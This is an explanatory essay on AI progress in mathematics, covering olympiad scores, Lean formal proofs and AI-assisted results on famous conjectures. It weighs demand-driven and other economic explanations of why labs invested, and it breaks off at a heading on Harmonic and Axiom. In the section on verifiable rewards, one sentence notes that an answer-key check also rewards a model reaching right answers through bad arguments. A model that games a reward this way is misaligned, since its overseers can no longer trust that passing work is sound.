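# Why AI mathematics advanced quickly despite weak commercial demand

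## What did AI achieve in mathematics, and why is it a puzzle?

Mathematics is one of the fields in which artificial intelligence has improved fastest. In July 2024 the best AI systems solved four of the six problems in the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, but they needed up to three days of computing and human help with the questions. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

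Hardly anyone was paying for AI mathematics. Harmonic, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, was valued at $1.45 billion in late 2025 while its system was still in a free test version. The company was not ready to announce how or when it would charge, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, solved a problem that carries a $1 million prize. It spent millions of dollars on computing for the work and said it would not claim the prize money, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

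AI advanced quickly in mathematics despite weak commercial demand, which the common demand-driven explanation of AI progress doesn't easily account for. According to that explanation, developers put their effort where people will pay for the result, so capabilities advance fastest there.

### The contest, the proofs and the checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students that began in 1959. Countries send teams of up to six, but each student works alone on six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. In 2024, 58 of 609 contestants reached the gold-medal threshold of 29 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical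 Olympiad problems* (2024). Contestants have to write proofs, unlike in exams that mark only the final answer (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026).

The first problem of the first contest was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every whole number n. It is much easier than today's problems and short enough to follow in full.

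A natural-language proof gives the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. For example, if a positive whole number k divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3, then it also divides twice the first, which is 42n + 8, and three times the second, which is 42n + 9. So k divides their difference, which is 1. That means k must be 1, and the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can't be simplified. Someone has to read the proof and agree with it. That takes a minute here, but Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2025 that a modern IMO proof runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade.

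A formal proof is the same kind of argument in a programming-like language, with every step explicit enough for a computer to check. Most AI work on formal proof uses Lean, which is both a language of this kind and the program that does the checking. In Lean the heart of the argument looks like this:

```
theorem common_divisor (n k : ℕ)
    (h1 : k ∣ 21 * n + 4) (h2 : k ∣ 14 * n + 3) : k ∣ 1 := by
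  have h3 : k ∣ 2 * (21 * n + 4) := h1.mul_left 2
  have h4 : k ∣ 3 * (14 * n + 3) := h2.mul_left 3
  have h5 : 3 * (14 * n + 3) = 2 * (21 * n + 4) + 1 := by ring
  rw [h5] at h4
  exact (Nat.dvd_add_right h3).mp h4
```

The vertical bar means "divides". The first two lines contain the statement that if k divides both numbers, then k divides 1. The next two lines do the doubling and tripling. The word "ring" makes Lean check an equation by ordinary algebra, and the last two lines subtract. If you change the 3 in the "h5" line to a 4, Lean reports an error because the equation is then false.

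Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small trusted core, has checked it. The kernel can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several checkers written by other programmers, since they are unlikely to all have the same bug (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs. The developers responded with more checkers (Breitner counts 36 in one public collection) and began building checkers that are themselves proven correct.

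A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one people care about. If someone had mistyped 21 as 14 in the theorem above, Lean would accept a proof that 14n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common divisor greater than 1, which is true of any two consecutive integers but is not the olympiad problem. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, says that for the Riemann hypothesis too, experts still have to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the books.

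Researchers can also use an automatic check to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training procedure rewards the attempts that pass. Suppose a model writes a hundred Lean proofs for the fraction problem and Lean accepts four, without anyone having to read the ninety-six failures. Training then makes the model more likely to produce text like those four, and the next round starts from a slightly better prover. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, used Lean this way to train AlphaProof, the system behind much of the 2024 result.

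The check can be much cruder than Lean. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program only has to compare the model's number with the answer key. However, this check also rewards a model that reaches the right answer through a bad argument.

### The olympiad record

In July 2024, Google DeepMind ran two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's IMO problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, and Joseph Myers, who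 chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions.

The 2024 systems were graded strictly but worked under easier conditions than human contestants. Google DeepMind reports that people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and that the systems took up to three days on some of them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, later said that a team that might miss bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold if its students had several days per question, or if the team leader rewrote the questions in a friendlier form. The 2024 systems had both advantages, so their 28 points show that they could find the proofs but are much weaker evidence of how they compared with a student who had nine hours.

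A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 without either allowance. Chen describes this score, which was exactly that year's threshold, as gold-medal-level performance. Both companies used general language models that read the official questions and wrote prose proofs within the contest's time limits, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. The seven-point gain was modest compared with the move from three days to four and a half hours and from hand-made Lean translations to the original text.

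The two results had different graders. OpenAI arranged its own grading, in which three former IMO medalists marked each proof independently and had to agree unanimously on the score. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model had no tools or internet access, and he published its proofs. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the IMO's coordinators, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions in parallel. It also had a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on approaching IMO questions. Tao declined to comment on any competition result if the company had not disclosed its method beforehand. His objection mainly concerns comparisons between models, or between models and students. It gives little reason to doubt that the models produced correct proofs of five hard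 problems.

Traders on prediction markets had thought a gold medal unlikely that year, and little about the products then on sale suggested otherwise. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that month, scored 11.9% on the same problems. OpenAI described its system as an experimental research model and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

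Harmonic's system, Aristotle, produced formal proofs in Lean for five of the six 2025 problems. Lean checked the proofs, as the medalists and coordinators had done for the other two companies, so people had to confirm only that the formal statements matched the questions.

By July 2026 the contest could measure little further progress in AI. Chen reports the first perfect score by an AI model, 42 points for dots-note-3.0 from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. The model was the lightest in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned all human intervention during the test and that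 the IMO's organizers graded its solutions. The article adds that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

InternetUA also reports a claim by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, that four other leading models all scored 42 when he gave them the questions. His trial is weaker evidence than the IMO's grading, but if the result is even roughly right, the olympiad no longer separates the best systems from one another.

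### From contest problems to open problems

The setters of an olympiad problem have a solution and know that a talented teenager can find it in an afternoon, but nobody has that assurance about a research problem. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that such a model has resolved.

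Four months later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, with a singularity forming in finite time. The company published a Lean proof alongside the written one.

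The Pioneer reports that the effort behind it began on September 1, when OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems without expecting it to solve any. The run grew from about 100 copies of the model working as agents to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours, and the Lean verification took another 17 hours.

There is a dispute over how much of the idea was the model's own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether their sessions had entered the model's training data. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but that it could not rule out that the model had benefited somewhat from de-identified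 data. The dispute is about credit and does not affect the proof.

In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. The totals vary depending on whether sources count papers, problems or results. Marketplace's *What it means when AI helps solve complex math problems* (2026) reports more than 700 papers on about 400 problems. Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable* gives 719 problems, but that figure looks like a count of papers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377 results and repeats a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

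On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided sessions. The hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on a single line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, since prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres notes.

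Nobody could have refereed the proof by reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof one day after its release. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves matches Mathlib's statement word for word, and several checkers accepted the exported proof, including two with their own correctness proofs. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why, and extracting the ideas from the code may take them years.

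On December 4, OpenAI's AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has that sphere's standard smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six papers describe infinitely many counterexamples, while the Lean proof covers only one, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two proofs. Lean has checked the one that uses monopoles, a tool from mathematical physics. The other builds on methods that Morrison helped invent, and Morrison has invited people to use their own AIs to formalize it.

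Few people had expected AI mathematics to advance this quickly. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

It is hard to say who would pay for a result about exotic four-dimensional spheres. Williams raises the possibility that AI models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which people do pay for. If demand steers AI progress, why did AI advance so early in mathematics?

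## What does a demand-driven explanation claim, and what would count against it?

The success of AI in mathematics refutes some demand-driven explanations but not others. Whether it refutes a particular explanation depends on whose money that explanation refers to and how much of AI's progress it attributes to that money.

### Karpathy's account

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, briefly stated the demand-driven view in a post on X in April 2026. He was trying to explain why a language model can reorganize a 100,000-line program yet advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. He had earlier attributed this to verifiability, meaning that models become good at tasks whose results a program can check. In the post, Karpathy (2026) added economics, "because revenue/TAM dictates what the frontier labs choose to package" into the data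 for reinforcement learning. TAM, or total addressable market, is the revenue a product would earn if every possible customer bought it. He wrote that he was still "not 100% satisfied" with the account.

He had explained the mechanism about ten days earlier, at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Labs train models in environments, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check on the result. In the transcript (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he says that labs build more environments for skills that are worth more in the economy, such as coding. He thought labs had probably left out many other verifiable tasks because the skills would not be useful enough. In summary, he said that models are strong where a task is "verifiable" and "labs care".

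A demand-driven explanation claims that money determines what labs train on, and that training determines what models can do. Either claim could fail, because a lab might train on something nobody pays for, or a model might pick up a skill as a by-product of other training. With mathematics, the doubt is mainly about the first claim, because labs did train models on mathematics, and Google DeepMind built AlphaProof solely for that purpose.

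Some training expenses follow the market closely. Several companies hire developers to copy the interfaces of commercial websites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and labs train agents on the copies to prepare them for the real sites. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Labs probably pay for these copies because they expect people to use the agents for tasks such as ordering food.

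Karpathy lists mathematics next to code among the fields where models peak, but he does not say who pays for the mathematics. His account also implies that demand is not enough to produce a capability. He said that some very valuable environments are missing from the labs' training, though he declined to name them. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) also complained that models write bloated and brittle code, and guessed that training does not reward good style. Customers would presumably pay for cleaner code.

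### Schmookler's demand-pull thesis

Economists have argued over a similar claim since the 1960s. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler argued that demand is a leading influence on how much people invent and what they invent. Most of his colleagues put more weight on advances in science and technology. In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer (1982) finds that the thesis rests on two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, and people apply it where there is profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because inventions for it pay better and partly because more people encounter the problems that need solving.

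Schmookler tested this by comparing how much each industry invested in equipment with the number of patents on equipment for that industry, for up to 23 American industries between 1936 and 1950. He assigned each patent to the industry that would use the equipment, so a patent on railroad equipment counted toward railroads even if it came from an electrical company. Investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the variation in patents between industries.

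The fit was much worse when Schmookler sorted patents by the industry that produced the invention. That industry's sales accounted for only about 43% of the variation. He thought some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, produce more inventions for every dollar of sales because they have much richer scientific knowledge. But he also thought this knowledge was adaptable, and that firms applied it wherever buyers made that profitable. In his theory, demand therefore largely determines what inventions are for, even though knowledge largely determines which industries produce them.

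Scherer repeated the test on a broader sample, using patents that 443 large corporations received in 1976 and 1977, sorted into 245 manufacturing categories. Investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in equipment patents, but his measures of demand accounted for only 15% to 20% of the variation in patents for industrial materials. All the relationships were still positive and statistically significant, though weaker than Schmookler had found.

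AI labs fit Schmookler's premises rather well. They have a rich body of techniques with many uses, and he would have expected them to apply it to whatever sells. AI mathematics looks like an exception, comparable to an industry with many patents and hardly any investment.

However, Scherer dropped about 34% of the patents in his sample because their uses were too broad to assign to any particular group of industries. His results therefore can't show whether demand drives inventions of that kind, which would probably include a method that makes a model reason better.

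### Whose money, and when?

"Demand" could refer to current revenue, expected revenue, derived demand or the willingness of investors to pay. These lead to different expectations about mathematics.

Current revenue is closest to what Schmookler measured, which was money that industries were already spending. If current revenue drives AI progress, mathematics should have improved well after fields with many paying customers, and labs should have assigned people to it only once sales appeared. Rapid progress without revenue contradicts this.

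Expected revenue is harder to test. Schmookler found that patent applications followed investment by about two years, but in Scherer's data patents tracked investment in the year the inventors did the work. Scherer thought this could be chance, or that corporate inventors were acting on demand before it had fully arrived. An AI lab could do the same. If a lab expected in 2024 to sell formal proofs to chip designers by 2030, a lack of sales in 2025 would not show that it was wrong, let alone that it had invested for some other reason.

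Evidence from the time of the investment could count against the claim that expected revenue motivated it. A lab that invests for future sales should have some idea of a product, a buyer and a price, and should cut back if it stops expecting those sales. Harmonic's silence about pricing in late 2025 is weak evidence against a plan for early sales, but it is not evidence against a plan for later ones.

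People who rely on expected revenue also need to say how long they would wait for it, because without a deadline, missing revenue could never count against their explanation. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) cites an estimate by the innovation researcher James Utterback that an innovation is used eight to fifteen years after the information behind it appears. Waiting a decade is therefore reasonable.

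Derived demand is demand for an input. A bakery buys flour because its customers buy bread, and a lab may train a model on mathematics because its customers buy code. This would make it unsurprising that mathematics earns nothing directly. If the explanation is right, the lab should check whether training on mathematics improves the model's code, prefer the kinds of mathematics that improve it most, and lose interest when the gains stop. It is more plausible for contest problems than for exotic four-dimensional spheres. Evidence that labs kept training models on mathematics despite knowing that the skill does not carry over to what they sell would refute the explanation.

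Investors who backed Harmonic bought shares in the company rather than proofs. If their willingness to pay drives progress, we would expect labs to work on whatever impresses investors and to make sure investors hear about it. Success without revenue is consistent with this explanation. It would count against the explanation if labs kept their best mathematical results to themselves, or if those results made no difference to the terms on which they raised money.

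It is doubtful that the last account is about demand, since it involves no customers. Investors may fund the company because they expect it to sell mathematics later, which is the expected-revenue account again. Or they may fund it because they see a gold-medal score as evidence that it has good researchers, in which case the explanation is prestige rather than demand.

Of the four, then, success without revenue can refute only the claim about current revenue.

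### How strong is the claim?

The claim that demand drives progress has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that AI never advances quickly without demand, which one clear counterexample would refute.

A more moderate claim is that demand is the main influence. This claim covers many fields, so a single exception weakens it but doesn't refute it. Even Schmookler's best result left 8% of the variation unexplained, and Scherer's left 46%. Suppose someone ranked twenty AI capabilities by how much customers pay for them and by how fast they improved, and the two rankings matched for every capability except mathematics. Demand could still be the main influence. If the rankings matched for only twelve, mathematics would be one of eight exceptions, and the claim would fail more broadly. Studying mathematics alone can't show which is the case.

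The weakest claim is that demand is one influence among several. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, hold that innovation needs both adequate technical knowledge and excellent judgment of the market, and few people would deny that customers affect what AI companies build. But the claim predicts very little, because it is compatible with either fast progress in mathematics or none.

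Karpathy's various statements cover the whole range. "Dictates" is a strong word, and it suggests that money is at least the main influence on what labs train on. In the conversation he was more cautious, and said that some of the unevenness in models has to do with what labs choose to focus on. His blog post also includes a summary that an AI model wrote from the conversation, with this rough formula:

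capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Read literally, the formula makes economic value necessary, because it multiplies its terms and a zero in any of them gives zero. If mathematics matched code on the other three terms but had a tenth of the economic value, the formula would give it a spike a tenth as large. The formula also counts money twice if revenue already determines what gets the labs' attention, as Karpathy wrote in his post. He published the summary as an experiment after checking it for glaring mistakes, so it would be unfair to hold him to the arithmetic. The cautious wording in the conversation is probably the best guide to what he thinks.

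The case of mathematics can therefore refute outright only the narrow claim that AI needs paying customers in a field before it can advance quickly there. It is one piece of evidence against the claim that current revenue is the main influence on how quickly AI advances.

### Wants, demand and "labs care"

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed them in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their findings invalid, mainly because the studies defined demand so broadly that it included quite different kinds of influence.

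Chidamber and Kon describe the error as confusing human wants, which have no limit, with market demand, and give a 1969 study by Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis as an example. Myers and Marquis found that market factors were the main stimulus for 45% of successful innovations, manufacturing for 30%, and recognition of a technical opportunity for 21%. They concluded that three-quarters of the innovations were responses to demand. But they had to add manufacturing to the market factors to reach that figure, and a factory manager who wants a machine to jam less often is not a customer offering money for a product.

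Mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, but economists define demand for proofs as the number that buyers would take at each possible price. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that demand pull should mean a demonstrable shift in that whole schedule. Suppose buyers would take 100 proofs a year at $10,000 each and 20,000 a year at $10. If AI cuts the price from $10,000 to $10, sales rise two-hundredfold because of the technology, even though buyers' willingness to pay has not changed. For demand to have driven the technology, buyers must have become willing to take more proofs at the old price before the labs invested.

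A Millennium Prize is the closest thing to a posted price for a theorem. The amount has not changed since 2000, so it cannot explain why AI solved one of the problems in 2026 rather than earlier. OpenAI is also not claiming the prize money.

Karpathy's phrase "labs care" can cause the same confusion. Labs invested in mathematics, so a defender of the demand-driven explanation can say that they must have seen a market, but if they had ignored it, the same defender could have said that there was no market. If the investment itself is the evidence of demand, nothing a lab does could count against the explanation. The phrase becomes empty only if someone takes it to mean that customers pay. It is harmless as Karpathy used it, because labs can care about something for any reason, including vanity.

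A demand-driven explanation needs evidence of demand that is independent of the decision to invest and predates it, such as a customer's budget, a signed contract or a sales forecast. Such evidence is easy to find for the copied websites, because people were spending money on food delivery long before any lab bought an imitation of DoorDash. Someone would have to find similar evidence for mathematics.

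Some of the older studies were also close to circular, a fault that is easy to repeat with AI. Project SAPPHO, a British study from the 1970s, compared innovations that succeeded commercially with similar ones that failed, and found that the successful firms had paid more attention to users' needs. Chidamber and Kon call this kind of finding close to a tautology, since a firm that ignores its users is unlikely to sell much. Anyone who studies only the AI products that sell well will likewise find that customers wanted them, and mathematics is a useful case partly because nobody picked it for its sales.

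The studies also dealt mostly with bringing products to market rather than inventing them. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for successful innovation and denied only that it is sufficient. A product can hardly succeed commercially without buyers, so this concedes less to the demand-driven explanation than it may sound. An inventor can work without buyers, and AI's achievements in mathematics are closer to invention. They show that a capability can exist without a market, but they are little evidence about whether a business could.

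Users can also steer developers without paying them. *Innovation Driving Industrial Dynamics* (Cantner and Guerzoni, 2009) separates two ideas that economists have called demand pull: the incentive that a large market provides, and the information that users give producers about what they need. Mathematicians supply plenty of this information for free. They publish lists of open problems, and experts wrote and vetted a Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had proved it. This may well have guided the labs' work, but it doesn't support a claim about revenue. Anyone who offers it as evidence of demand should say which of the two ideas they mean.

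### Why firms pay for research nobody has ordered

Companies funded research without obvious buyers long before AI labs existed. Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, asked why firms fund basic research when its results are uncertain and competitors can often use them too. The same puzzle applies to a published theorem, since OpenAI's competitors can use its Navier–Stokes result as freely as OpenAI can.

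Part of Rosenberg's answer is that basic research is a very long-term investment. Established firms can wait for the return, and smaller firms with venture capital may bet on a large one. Both still expect revenue, but in the distant future. This describes Google DeepMind and Harmonic reasonably well.

He also pointed out that firms often make basic discoveries by accident during applied work. This happened a little in AI mathematics, since OpenAI's success with Navier–Stokes surprised the company. But once the work was going well, the company clearly chose to pay for more.

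Discoveries can also become profitable in markets that nobody had in mind. Chidamber and Kon describe how medical research on cell metabolism led to high-fructose corn syrup, a very profitable sweetener. The later profits are not evidence that the biologists were looking for a sweetener. Likewise, large profits from AI mathematics in 2035 would not alone show that the labs invested in 2024 to earn them.

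Another of Rosenberg's reasons is that a firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal cite evidence that firms which do their own research are better at using what outsiders discover. An AI lab that employs mathematicians can presumably make better use of new academic work on reasoning and proof, which could improve products that have nothing to do with theorems. If the lab invests for that reason, the demand is derived, though the link between the theorems and what customers buy is indirect and hard to trace.

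Basic research can also show buyers that a firm is competent. Rosenberg had in mind unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only customer. A company choosing between language models also can't easily judge their general quality, so an olympiad medal may help to persuade it. In that case the mathematics helps to sell the model, even though the customer isn't paying for mathematics.

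Finally, Rosenberg mentions that researchers' aims may differ from their employer's. Many people who build AI models like mathematics, and some competed in olympiads. If they steered their companies toward the subject because they found it interesting, demand had no part in the choice, even if revenue from other products paid their salaries.

Such freedom may still depend on the company's expectations. At its peak in the late 1960s, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, employed 15,000 people, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that research fell from 28% of corporate research and development in the United States in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. They connect the decline with a fall in the value of research to the firms that paid for it and with a growing supply of inventions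 from universities and start-ups. Companies paid for research without an immediate buyer, in some cases for decades, but many stopped when they could get inventions elsewhere.

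## How weak was the demand for AI mathematics?

People ask AI for a great deal of mathematics, but mostly for schoolwork and ordinary calculations, such as solving a quadratic equation or working out how much concrete to order. Students alone send AI hundreds of millions of messages a week. Olympiad proofs and Millennium problems called for different abilities, the ones wanted by mathematicians trying to prove theorems and by chip designers who need a guarantee that a circuit always adds correctly. But mathematicians send so few messages that they hardly show up in the statistics, and Harmonic, one of the best-funded startups in formal proof, did not announce a product for chip designers until October 2026.

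### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to the data. A language model sorted each message by topic, and the researchers didn't read the messages themselves. They checked the model's accuracy by comparing its labels with human judgments.

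Rediff's *How The World Uses ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, in rounded figures, 10% of ChatGPT messages asked for tutoring or teaching, 4% were about computer programming and 3% asked for mathematical calculations. Chatterji and colleagues report that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 3% of that is 540 million.

The true number of calculations was probably lower, because the 3% is an average over more than a year in which technical topics made up a shrinking share of messages. According to figures quoted in the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), technical help, which includes calculation, programming and data analysis, fell from 18% of work-related messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. In another dataset, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that mathematics was 36% less common as a topic with the GPT-4o model than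 with the older GPT-3.5. The share of mathematics could fall even if people kept asking about it, because they had also started asking about their health and many other things.

These categories don't separate students from everyone else. Tutoring covers every school subject, and according to the blog post, a student who has ChatGPT complete an assignment would probably count under writing or technical help instead. Some of the 540 million calculations are therefore homework, but it is hard to say how many.

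The study also leaves out two groups who may use a lot of mathematics. It covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and so misses companies and universities with Enterprise, Business or Education subscriptions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. It also excludes minors, as David Deming, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). Most people with mathematics homework are minors, so the study must undercount the use of ChatGPT for that homework.

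Message counts are also a poor guide to how much customers spend. Programming and calculation have similar shares in the study, at 4% and 3%, but the study doesn't count work done in dedicated programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, which many professional programmers may use, as ITPro notes. OpenAI's statistics on its consumer plans also exclude Codex, its own coding product, according to the company's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

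### Homework

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that people in the United States send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the busiest point of the school year, and more than 180 million a week in summer. The messages cover social studies, languages, the sciences and mathematics, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for mathematics.

Coursework is a large part of ChatGPT's use elsewhere too. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 18.5% of the Indian conversations were for work and 61.5% were personal, which leaves about a fifth for coursework. The Indian sample was fairly young and included many students, so coursework's share among all Indian users is probably lower.

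Much of this use brings in little money. College students could get the normally paid Plus plan for free in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Issue 5* (2026), a newsletter for educators. But a company can give students a free plan in the hope that they will pay after they graduate. People aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, so a lab had a good commercial reason to make its models reliable at algebra and calculus. Demand may well explain AI's progress up to about that level.

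Demand for homework help is a much less plausible explanation for progress beyond homework-level mathematics. Hardly any homework requires an original proof several pages long. In mid-2025, The Information reported that models from the top developers still gave wrong answers when asked whether 9.11 is bigger or smaller than 9.8. A few weeks later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the IMO. If the labs had been prioritizing homework, they would presumably have fixed decimal comparisons first. This is only weak evidence, though, since a model can be reliable on nearly all homework and still fail one notorious question.

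Students may also need better teaching more than a model that is better at mathematics. *Learning Never Stops* describes a randomized study of nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Those with unrestricted access to AI did better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. A tutor that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this loss. A lab that wanted to win over schools would probably have gained more from working on such hints than from solving olympiad problems.

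### Calculation at work

Most everyday calculation is easier still. A model doesn't need to be able to prove theorems to work out the builder's concrete order or add up an invoice, because it can run a calculator or a short program. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) attributes part of the recent improvement in mathematics to such tools.

Some applied problems are much harder and worth money. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who works on optimization (the search for the best option among many), began testing ChatGPT on scheduling problems in 2023. A baseball season's schedule must follow strict rules, such as never having a team play two games at once, and should follow softer ones about rest days where possible. The early model left out some constraints and failed on schedules of realistic size. By 2025, models that reason at length before answering solved the same kind of problem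 reliably. Airlines and delivery companies also need schedules, so some paying customers did stand to gain from better mathematical reasoning.

However, a lab that wanted those customers could have trained its models on schedules. A program can check whether a team is scheduled for two games at the same time about as easily as Lean can check a proof. Demand for scheduling gives a lab a reason to improve its models' reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the lab would train them on olympiad problems. To choose those problems, the lab would also have to believe that skill at writing proofs carries over to making schedules.

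### Research mathematics

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT was receiving nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, up from 5.7 million at the start of the year. OpenAI based these figures on a random sample of anonymized conversations. It counted a message as advanced if it was research-oriented and required graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer competently. Nearly 1.3 million people a week were discussing such topics in January 2026.

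The 8.4 million messages are equal to about 0.05% of the 18 billion that people sent each week in mid-2025, or one in 2,100. Only some of them are about mathematics, because the group also includes physicists, chemists and biologists, and its members send messages about coding nearly twelve times as often as typical users. If a fifth of the advanced messages were about mathematics, which is only a guess, the share for mathematics would be about 0.01%.

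The two numbers aren't fully comparable. The 18 billion is from July 2025 and the 8.4 million is from the end of the year, when the total had probably grown, so the real share may be smaller than 0.05%. The 18 billion also comes from a study of consumer plans, while OpenAI doesn't specify which plans the 8.4 million covers. If only the 8.4 million includes university subscriptions, the 0.05% is again too high. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out mathematicians who used other companies' models. But even if the true number of advanced messages was ten times as high, it would be only about 0.5% of the total.

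School mathematics is a far larger market. If only one in twenty of the American coursework messages in the summer of 2026 was about mathematics, that would be 9 million messages a week, more than ChatGPT received worldwide on advanced science and mathematics at the end of 2025.

A small group of customers can still be a good market if they pay enough. If a tenth of the 1.3 million people were doing mathematics, and half of those subscribed at $20 a month only because ChatGPT could help with it, those 65,000 subscribers would bring in $15.6 million a year. These assumptions are invented, and the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower. For comparison, Harmonic raised $120 million in a single funding round.

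Ryu's own research shows that AI could be very useful to a mathematician while generating little revenue. He worked with ChatGPT from 8 p.m. to midnight on three consecutive evenings, and on the third they solved an open problem about Nesterov acceleration, a well-known technique for speeding up optimization. He estimated that ChatGPT had let him explore ideas three to ten times as fast. Ryu has since joined OpenAI to work on improving its models' mathematics.

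### Harmonic and Axiom

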